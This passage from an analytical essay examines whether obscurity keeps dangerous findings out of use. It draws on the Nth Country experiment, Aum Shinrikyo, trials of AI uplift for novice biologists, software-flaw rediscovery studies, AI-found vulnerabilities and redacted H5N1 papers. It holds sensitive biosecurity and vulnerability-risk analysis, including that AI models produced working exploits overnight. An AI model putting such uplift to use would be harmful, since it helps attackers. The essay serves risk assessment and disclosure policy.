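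Successful searches can also go unnoticed. If the F-117 had stayed secret, Ufimtsev's book might still look like harmless theory. The known cases may therefore exaggerate how easily outsiders find obscure work or understate how often they use it, and collecting more cases of the same kind won't show which.

Huffman's compounds give a rough idea of how often outsiders use little-read findings. Forensic chemists have found perhaps twenty of his 400 or so compounds in products on sale, or about one in twenty. That figure is biased upwards as an estimate for chemistry in general, because nobody would have counted his compounds if Spice had never contained one. It also counts each molecule separately. Counted by researcher, the rate is one out of one, which was the relevant figure for Huffman because he had to live with whatever happened to any of his compounds.

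A fair sample would start with the papers instead of the misuses. Researchers could take every paper that described a new psychoactive compound in, say, 1985, and group them by how many readers or citations each had after five years, before anyone looked up the outcomes. Then they would check which compounds later appeared in drug seizures or poisoning reports. The follow-up would have to last decades, since a study that stopped after twenty years would have recorded norbolethone and the nitazenes as safe, or nearly so.

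Such a study would have to be large. If outsiders eventually used 4% of widely read papers and 2% of obscure ones, researchers would need about 1,140 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A smaller study could still put an upper limit on the rate for obscure papers. If researchers followed 300 of them and found that outsiders had used none, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. If they noticed only half of all uses, the limit would rise to about 2%.

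Even then, the study would confuse findability with demand, since most of the compounds might have gone unused because nobody wanted them. To separate the two, researchers could run an experiment with harmless technical results from papers with very different readerships. They would tell specialists who had never seen the results what need each one meets, then record how many found the paper and how long they took. This would measure the middle term of the risk formula directly and count failed searches, which are missing from the historical record.

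## Did obscurity or difficulty keep weapons knowledge out of use?

Libraries have held much of the science behind nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for decades, and hardly anyone outside a government has used it to build one. As with the nitazenes, this record counts in favour of obscurity only if people looked for the information and failed to find it. In two well-documented cases, an experiment and a real weapons programme, people who looked found a great deal of it.

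### Three physicists and the open literature

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates, to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry in Washington about which country would get the bomb next.

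According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published the surviving records, the physicists could get computing help but had to put every message to the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression. They chose the harder of the two bomb designs that the United States had used in 1945, partly because it interested them more. The work took nearly three years instead of the one the laboratory had planned. In April 1967 they staged a hypothetical test and judged their design credible without a real one.

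Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the experiment proves much. Censors removed nearly everything that would show whether the bomb would have worked, and two reviewers at the time thought the physicists' confidence in its power was unwarranted. The best contrary evidence he could find was Dobson's recollection that James Frank, a senior weapons designer, compared the likely explosion to Hiroshima. According to the Archive's documents, Frank also told government audiences that the experiment had succeeded, but the technical grounds for that claim are still secret.

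If he was right, the result counts against relying on obscurity. The physicists worked from a large literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors. The information they needed was scattered, but that didn't stop them because they knew what to look for. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not known. In Bostrom's terms, they started with the idea hazard and then looked for the data.

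They didn't build anything, though. The project's cost estimate for a plant to produce the nuclear material was about $60 million, plus $10 million a year and a staff of several hundred. The Archive still considers access to that material the most significant barrier to new nuclear powers. Frank also doubted that any three physicists could have done the work, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. (That is a less exclusive group than he made it sound.)

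Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is usable only by something like a large state. Whether the same information is dangerous or harmless depends on the money, time, equipment and practical skill of the group that has it.

### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had a lot of money and members with scientific training. In the first half of the 1990s it tried to make biological and chemical weapons and also had nuclear ambitions. On 20 March 1995 its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured.

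Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, led a long study of how the cult had pursued weapons. His team interviewed and wrote to former leaders, some of whom were on death row, according to NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) published the findings as *Aum Shinrikyo*, and Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) added a second edition with more on the cult's difficulties.

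Scientists in the Aum Shinrikyo cult read the published literature, so obscurity hadn't kept it from them, but they still failed at most of what they tried. They attempted several biological attacks and killed nobody. Their chemical attacks killed people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and then in Tokyo, but the large chemical plant they built never worked as intended.

When the study came out, Danzig attributed the difference between the cult's chemical and biological work to biology requiring "a hands-on feel", whereas appropriately trained chemists can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied viruses, but the cult was mostly trying to use bacteria, although the two fields seem close.

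Lack of skill was not the cult's only problem. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* also attributes its failures to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. A group with the same books and more rational leaders might have got further, so the case is much better evidence that obscurity failed than that difficulty will stop other groups. It is also only one case. Even if half of all such groups could make a working biological weapon, there would be a 50% chance that the first to try would fail.

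Bleek points out in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that failure didn't discourage the cult either. It put more effort into chemical weapons, so the difficulty of making biological weapons protected people only from those weapons.

### What the written instructions leave out

Danzig's "feel" is an example of tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully learn from written descriptions. Two scholars have argued that the need for tacit knowledge has held back biological weapons more than secrecy has.

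In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied state programmes as well as Aum. One Soviet plant had the written procedures for a weapon that an older plant had already made, and it brought in experienced staff, but it still needed years to reproduce the weapon. She also found that people pass on know-how by working side by side for a long time, so a programme that separates its staff to keep its work secret makes that work harder.

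For *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel talked to the scientists who in 2002 had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. She found that the work depended on a skill that even trained colleagues struggled to reproduce, although press reports had suggested that almost anyone could now do the same.

Jia, Bostock, Mak and four fellow scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think people now rely too heavily on this barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), they write that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different kinds of skill. Some are physical, like steady hands, and some are shared across a team. A third kind, which they call weak tacit knowledge, is expert judgment that somebody could write down, or already has written down somewhere hard to find.

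That last kind matters because part of what looks like difficulty is actually obscurity. A group stuck on an experiment may need a tip that is already in an old thesis or a forum post. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the most hazardous piece of a puzzle is the hardest to discover, and that it might be the know-how for a technique instead of an experimental result. A little-read practical note could therefore help a stuck group more than the famous discovery it supports.

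Jia and colleagues also argue that a beginner can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks, while expert judgment takes years, and that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basics. Aum's experience fits this view poorly, since its members had years to work and more than basic skills. But they had few people to ask when their experiments failed, and a chatbot might now be able to explain what went wrong.

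### Can AI supply the missing skill?

OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities by early 2025, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do the physical work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that used safe materials to model the steps of making a virus. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. It taught participants only how to stay safe and, before the random split, how to use AI models in general.

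Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five without it (6.6%). This null result is weak because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and at the actual rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the team devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

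Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, as one would expect if people learn the missing skill by watching.

Bad advice also explains some of the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the trial with a colleague, using the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. One task began with a planning step done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but only 12 of them finished the task, so poor lab skills seemed to be the problem. However, many of the 56 had hedged by requesting several options, and the notebooks showed that only 29 tried a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes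 behind the bad plans, so a repeat of the trial might well show a larger benefit.

A pilot study at Los Alamos points the same way, though it had only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task, five with AI and five without. Three of those with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of those without. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three successes for the group without AI, but its own counts add up to two. Staff helped people who got stuck, so both groups' totals are hard to interpret.

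AI helps beginners far more with computer-based tasks than with hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked 57 novices to solve biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI, so the comparison slightly favors the novices. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

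The trials suggest that by 2025 AI had removed much of the difficulty of understanding a paper but little of the difficulty of carrying out its methods. All the trials tested novices, most of whom fall below Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. But a hostile group could hire a specialist who already has the practical skills and may lack only good advice. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* makes a similar point about AI agents that operate specialist biology software. These agents let beginners use the software, and they also let experts try far more designs than they could alone.

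### How many people are trying?

In *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (2025), security consultant Sara Harmouch argues that Aum failed because it lacked capability, not intent, and that cheaper equipment, commercial suppliers and AI have since weakened the technical barriers. She says al-Qaeda still writes about wanting weapons of mass destruction and has regained safe havens while American intelligence has shifted its focus elsewhere.

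Harmouch concedes that direct evidence of weapons work is limited and that nobody outside al-Qaeda knows how much it uses the new tools. Her claim that people with modest training can now design dangerous organisms is also hard to reconcile with the trial in which about one novice in seventeen finished the core tasks. But she offers another explanation for the quiet decades, crediting them mainly to intelligence services that broke up laboratories and arrested the people in them. The laboratories included that of al-Qaeda's anthrax project, which had produced no usable weapon when American forces arrived. If she is right, neither obscurity nor difficulty fully explains the quiet.

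The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone tries to use weapons knowledge. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state groups or individuals to make and spread airborne biological weapons. One was Aum's, and the other was the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI attributed the letters to a scientist at an Army research laboratory, who would have had little need of an obscure paper.

AI companies can now see some searches that once left no record. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude model for biological research that raised concerns about weapons. Anthropic published the cases in September 2026. Five is a small number for such a widely used product, but it includes only the cases that Anthropic noticed and chose to publish. These users were scientists, unlike the beginners in the trials.

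In the earlier formula, the rarity of interested groups lowers the chance that anyone searches, whatever authors publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new group every ten years wants a particular result and searches for it once. It finds a famous paper with probability 0.95 and an obscure one with probability 0.5, and has a 5% chance of being able to use what it finds. Misuse would then happen about once in 210 years with the famous paper and once in 400 years with the obscure one. If AI raised the chance of being able to use the result to 25%, the obscure paper would lead to misuse about once in 80 years. Obscurity roughly halves the risk in this example, so a fivefold increase in usability would more than cancel its protection. Obscurity would protect even less against a group as stubborn as Aum, which would search more than once.

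Forecasters expect AI to increase the overall danger by less than it increases novices' success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Presumably they thought much of the danger comes from accidents or from people who aren't novices.

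Danzig, who had spent years talking to people who tried to make such weapons, compared the risk from groups like Aum to Russian roulette. Most attempts fail, but even a long run of failures doesn't show how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

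## How long do unpublicised software flaws stay hidden?

Too few groups have tried to build weapons for anyone to work out how often obscurity fails. Software flaws are common, and many software makers keep dated records of who reported each one, so researchers have measured how long it takes for a second person to find the same flaw.

A vulnerability is a bug that weakens a program's security, for example by letting an outsider run commands on someone else's computer. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the maker hasn't yet released a fix, or patch. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about it. An undiscovered flaw is obscure rather than secret, because nobody has noticed it even though the program may be on millions of computers and, in open-source projects, anyone can read the code.

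Someone who finds a flaw can keep quiet, tell everyone at once (full disclosure), or tell the maker first and the public after a delay (coordinated disclosure). Security researchers who choose coordinated disclosure usually set a deadline for going public, because some makers are slow to act without one. CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports between finders and makers, had a standard deadline of 45 days in the early 2000s. Until the maker releases a patch, users depend on no attacker finding the same flaw. The rediscovery rate is the chance that a second party finds it independently.

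### Is it worth looking for flaws?

If rediscovery is rare, people who hunt for flaws and disclose them may be doing more harm than good, as Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and discloses it along with a patch. Attackers learn of it too, and break into computers whose owners are slow to install the patch. If the researcher says nothing, there may never be an attack. But with probability p an attacker finds the flaw independently and exploits it privately until somebody notices, and then the public attacks follow anyway. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected damage only if

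p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage.

p has to be above 50% if private attacks do as much damage as public ones, and above 91% if they do a tenth as much.

To estimate p, Rescorla checked whether programs yield fewer new flaws as they age, as they should if hunters are using up the supply. The evidence in a public database was so weak that he couldn't rule out an effectively endless supply, in which two people would hardly ever find the same flaw. The most favourable reading of his data gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years.

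Rescorla added that even if an attacker always finds the flaw eventually, most people would rather have the damage later than now. If they discount future damage by 3% a year, an attacker's discovery must cause at least 12% more damage than the researcher's for disclosure to be worthwhile. At a discount rate of 12%, it must cause at least 52% more. Rescorla thought differences that large were unlikely, because attackers who use a flaw widely tend to reveal it. He also said that his data were poor and that he hadn't shown that looking for flaws is useless.

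A mailing-list participant objected that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that few people had studied how often this happens and that the question was still open.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, used Microsoft's security bulletins to estimate how often flaws are rediscovered. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws between 2002 and 2004. Ozment confirmed that 14 of these (7.7%) had each been reported independently by two or three people before the patch came out. The true rate was probably higher, since anyone who found a flaw after the patch had no reason to report it.

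Ozment also explained why hunters tend to find the same flaws. They use similar tools, and when somebody discovers a new type of mistake or a neglected kind of program, others look for more of the same. Rescorla had assumed that people find flaws in roughly random order.

This counters the claim that rediscovery is negligible, but it doesn't show that disclosure is worthwhile. At a rediscovery rate of 7.7%, private attacks would have to do twelve times as much damage as public ones to satisfy Rescorla's inequality. But that rate covers only the months before a patch, and the chance of rediscovery over several years could be much higher.

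### Two estimates from 2017

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that develops them. They estimated that an exploit and the flaw behind it last 6.9 years on average after the group finds the flaw. A quarter last less than 18 months, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.8% of the flaws in the group's stock. Neither the type of flaw nor the type of software clearly predicted which exploits would last.

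If outsiders had found flaws at a steady rate of 5.8% a year, the average life of a flaw would have been about seventeen years, not 6.9, so the rate can't have been steady. It varied a good deal from year to year, and outsiders often found a flaw either within the first year or not for a long time.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) reached a higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the records of four open-source projects, and found that a second party had also reported 12.7% of them. Most repeat reports for Android and Chrome came within a month of the first. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software generated and repeat reports from the same person.

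| Study | Flaws | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | Another independent report before the patch | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 in private hands, 2002–2016 | An outsider found and disclosed the flaw | 0.9% in 90 days, 5.8% in a year, 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 in open-source software, 2009–2017 | A report from a second party, usually before the patch | 12.7% overall, from 3.5% (OpenSSL) to 21.9% (Android) |

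The studies disagree partly because they sampled different flaws. The RAND group kept flaws that were useful for breaking into computers. Ablon and Bogart think such a group and people who report their finds look for different flaws and use different methods. Herr and colleagues counted cases where any two parties reported the same flaw, and easy flaws attract more finders. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finders, told them it saw repeat reports for 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one severity level lower.

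Rediscoveries can also go uncounted because records are incomplete. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before two teams found it within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only one team, so one of the best-known cases of rediscovery is missing from the data.

Both studies also miss the rediscoveries that matter most for security, those by attackers who keep the flaw secret. A secret discovery doesn't end a flaw's life in RAND's data or add a second report to Chrome's. The 6.9-year figure measures how long a flaw stays out of public view, and a hostile group may have known about it for much of that time.

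### What happens after disclosure?

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, detected some of the attackers who exploit flaws before disclosure. They used the antivirus company Symantec's records of files that consenting customers had downloaded on 11 million computers. After a flaw was disclosed, they could search the records for earlier files that had exploited it. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days in use.

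The attacks Bilge and Dumitras studied lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. They regard these as minimum figures. Rescorla had cited an estimate that attackers' discoveries leak out in about a month, so he may have underestimated the damage from private attacks.

But the attacks were small, with 15 of the 18 flaws each affecting fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000, even though defenders then knew what to look for.

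This is evidence that low publicity limits harm. Low publicity mostly held back the many attackers who use whatever flaws become public, while a few skilled groups already had the flaws and chose their targets. One of the 18 flaws was among those that the Stuxnet worm used in 2010 to attack industrial control systems. Other malicious software had already been using it for more than two years, while its obscurity protected nearly everyone except the attackers' targets.

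Publicity also helps defenders. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares flaws that finders announced to everyone with flaws they first reported privately. Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) describe their study in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, a post for LSE's business blog. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 firms. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner. The total number of attacks was about the same.

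Ransbotham and Mitra think the attacks ended sooner because full disclosure made defenders act faster, which led attackers to move on to other flaws. They don't conclude that either policy is better. Full disclosure sped up attacks most when people were reporting many other flaws, which suggests attackers take advantage when defenders are busy.

### What has AI changed?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Later that month Mozilla said that a single release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws the model had found.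 By comparison, Herr and colleagues had counted 1,119 Firefox flaws of any severity over five years.

Five million tests failed to find the FFmpeg flaw, but they were too similar to be good evidence that it would stay hidden. Many similar searches can likewise miss an obscure paper that a different kind of search would find.

Nobody seems to have published a rediscovery rate for flaws that AI can find, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. Ozment thought that people who use similar tools find similar flaws, and attackers and defenders can now run similar models. In 2025 Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in the database software SQLite that only attackers knew about. At RAND's rate of 5.8% a year, more than half of a set of flaws would still be undiscovered after ten years, but if AI raised the rate to 50% a year, only about one in a thousand would be.

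Heavy use of AI by defenders could eventually reduce the supply of flaws, a reduction Rescorla could hardly detect in his data. But finding a flaw doesn't remove it, and when Anthropic announced its results, software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. Microsoft's record of roughly 972 repairs in September 2026 shows how much work large companies and their customers now face. In many open-source projects, volunteers do this work.

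Attackers also need less time to exploit a flaw. The private group in RAND's study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw it had found into a working exploit. Anthropic said that engineers with no security training had asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Attackers were speeding up before AI could do this. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that the average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019 to five days for those exploited in 2023.

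Attackers sometimes seem to be active before a maker discloses a flaw. GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* (2026) covers 103 days of internet traffic aimed at equipment from 18 makers of network hardware. Of 104 surges, 68 came before the disclosure of a flaw in the same maker's products, by a median of 11 days. GreyNoise sells this kind of monitoring, and a surge aimed at a maker's equipment doesn't prove that anyone knew about the particular flaw. But the company's statistical tests indicated that the pattern was more than coincidence.

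All this makes it harder to decide how long to delay publication under coordinated disclosure. A software maker with hundreds of flaws to repair needs more time, but the person who reports a flaw has more reason to fear that an attacker will find it within weeks.

### A flaw that is expensive to repair

Locks are an example of a flaw that can be repaired but that few people will pay to fix. In 2003, the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. Locksmiths had used master keys for about a century and regarded the inner workings of locks as restricted knowledge. By Blaze's later account, they argued that repair would be hugely expensive, so everyone was better off keeping the weakness quiet.

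Blaze rejects this argument, but he concedes that silence "kind of worked, for about a hundred years". It stopped working when people from more open fields began to study locks. Blaze found the method subtle in purely mechanical terms but obvious to a cryptographer, so people who thought like locksmiths were the least likely to notice the weakness.

Readers of his account doubted that silence had worked so well. One pointed out that a violent man with a locksmith friend could have used the weakness against a former partner without anyone hearing about it. Another said the trade had had a hundred years to solve the problem. Both have a point, since the absence of known burglaries is weak evidence that the weakness went unused, and the silence gave locksmiths little reason to design a better system.

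Publication helped people who could fix the problem on their own. When friends of Blaze live in a building with a master key, he makes them change to a lock that only one key opens. Someone can still force the door in an emergency, and he says the repair isn't very expensive. Replacing every lock in a hotel or university is a much bigger job. The paper made the weakness better known but didn't make it much cheaper for owners of such buildings to fix.

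### Which results apply to scientific findings?

The rediscovery rate measures how likely an attacker is to get knowledge without the publication, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. They think finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. If so, rediscovery rates should be lower in science, and an unpublished finding might stay hidden longer than the 6.9 years in RAND's data. A low rate also means that publication causes more of the harm that follows, because fewer attackers would have worked out the finding themselves.

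An openly posted paper is less protected than an undiscovered software flaw, because the paper already states the result and a searcher only has to find it. Its authors can't count on it staying hidden for 6.9 years. They also shouldn't expect attackers to respond as they do to a software disclosure, which security companies and news sites spread to everyone concerned. An obscure paper lies somewhere between an undiscovered flaw and a publicised one, and the software studies didn't measure anything like it.

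The largest difference from software flaws is still that many scientific findings have no patch. Some weaknesses are hard to repair because they are also useful habits. In one case that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The victim trusted a familiar voice, which people can't easily stop doing.

In Ransbotham and Mitra's study, full disclosure left the total number of attacks about the same because attacks that started sooner also ended sooner. There is little reason to expect that result without a patch or some other defence, because attacks would still start sooner but defenders could do nothing to end them.

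Rescorla's case for silence also becomes stronger. In his model, disclosure prevents harm by getting the hole closed before an attacker finds it. If nobody can close the hole, disclosure prevents nothing, even when an attacker is certain to find it eventually, and silence at least postpones the harm. Disclosure could still be worthwhile if it led somebody to develop a countermeasure, but a paper that few people read may not reach anyone who can.

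## Can a warning or a sudden silence lead searchers to obscure work?

Someone who knows about a dangerous paper could warn people who can develop a countermeasure. But attackers may also hear the warning and go looking for the paper. The paper can then lose its obscurity even though nothing in it has changed.

Bostrom's attention hazard covers cases like this, and a rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a group has 200 ideas for doing harm, only one of which would work, and needs a month to check each. Finding the one that works will take about 100 months on average, or more than eight years. If the group then hears something that points to ten ideas, and the one that works is certain to be among them, the average falls to five and a half months. If the chance that it is among them is only 50%, the average is still only about four and a half years. Even at 50%, the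 difference is greater for a group that would have given up after two years, because its chance of success rises from 12% to 54%.

In the earlier risk formula, a signal like this mainly raises the chance that a group searches at all. It may also raise findability, because people who discuss a danger tend to use the words a searcher would need.

### A warning that al-Qaeda heard

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, a surgeon who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to the head of its military committee about biological and chemical weapons. He said al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how simple they were to make. An American journalist found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell.

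He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997, during a dispute over Iraq's weapons, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of the scene reportedly turned up in Afghanistan. But George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, thought that Aum's attack on the Tokyo underground had prompted al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction. If so, the group would have got the idea from the news even if Western officials had kept quiet.

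After reading most of one book, Zawahiri sent his colleague a list of other works it had led him to, including articles in Science and the New England Journal of Medicine and decades-old books. He also thought that finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest way forward.

The programme began that May with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first specialist, a Pakistani microbiologist, couldn't get the bacteria he wanted and complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, who had only a bachelor's degree, was working in a Kandahar laboratory when the American-led invasion ended the project in 2001, before it had produced a usable weapon.

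If Zawahiri's explanation is right, the warnings persuaded a group to search but did not make it competent. A richer or better-trained group could have done more with the same hint. The warnings also had a legitimate purpose. A month after the television appearance, Cohen announced a plan to vaccinate American troops against anthrax. But the claim that the weapons were easy to make caught Zawahiri's attention, and the Pentagon could have argued for vaccination without repeating that claim in public.

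### The missing fission papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. By early 1942 Flerov was an air force lieutenant stationed at Voronezh, where he went to the university library to see how physicists abroad had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb.

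He was right. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, had been urging colleagues since 1939 to withhold their results. From 1940, American journals sent papers on the subject to a committee that could ask authors to delay publication, and most agreed.

Flerov wrote to several people, including Stalin in April 1942. Soviet spies had already reported on British plans for a bomb in the autumn of 1941, though popular accounts often treat Flerov's letter to Stalin as the start of the Soviet bomb. The government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, but it made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima. It isn't clear that Stalin read the letter. It probably strengthened a case that officials were already hearing from the spies, but it couldn't show them what the Americans had learned.

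The Americans' silence gave away the idea, in Bostrom's terms, but it also kept valuable data from Germany. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a less favourable result of their own and relied on scarce heavy water, though historians disagree about how much this held them back.

Flerov could notice the gap because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics. If 20 papers a year appear on a subject at random intervals, the chance of six months without one is about 1 in 22,000, so a reader who sees such a gap can be almost certain that something has changed. If only one paper a year appears, the chance is 61%, and a reader can infer almost nothing from the gap.

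An author in a neglected field can therefore usually stop publishing without alerting anyone, unless somebody is already following their work. The drug makers who used David Nichols's papers might well have noticed if he had suddenly stopped publishing on one family of molecules.

### A request to leave out the methods

The H5N1 papers that Schneier wrote about in 2012 came from Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Each team had made a version of the bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board asked Science and Nature to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

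Anyone following the news now knew that two teams had succeeded and that the board considered their methods the dangerous part. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to people who needed them. The advisory board then read revised versions and reversed its advice at the end of March, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

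Six months after the board's request, the details it had wanted to protect had appeared in two of the world's best-known journals, and far more people had learned where to look because of the dispute. The board was not responsible for all of that attention, since Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011 and journalists had reported on them before the board gave its advice. The revised papers also made it clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, contrary to what some reports had implied. The dispute also did some good by hurrying the American government into adopting a policy for reviewing such research. No one is known to have misused either paper.

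A redaction in a little-read paper could do more to attract searchers than this one did, because it might be the only thing about the paper that anyone discussed.

### What a vague announcement gave away

In late 2026, AI companies had to make similar decisions about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. Anthropic published one set of findings, which concerned lattices. These mathematical structures underlie the main post-quantum standards, a new generation of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

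Anthropic shared the work with outside cryptographers on 16 November and with the American government, then published it on 30 November. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the main result is a way for a quantum computer to attack certain lattice problems. The method outperforms older attacks only on problems far larger than those in use. Against the current standards, it would need vastly more computation than the older attacks, which are already infeasible. Other results in the collection strengthened the case for a different kind of lattice system.

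Publishing therefore gave attackers nothing they could use soon, and it let other researchers check and extend the work. The group advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and build systems that let them switch schemes quickly. It also asked AI companies to report which systems they had tried to break and which had resisted. Such a report would help defenders choose a system, but attackers would take an interest in any well-known system not listed as having resisted.

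On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but didn't name the systems. It urged the operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, and joined two other agencies in saying that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The next day a British official, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work. He also declined to identify the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

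Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then explained on 5 December that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates they made the discoveries.

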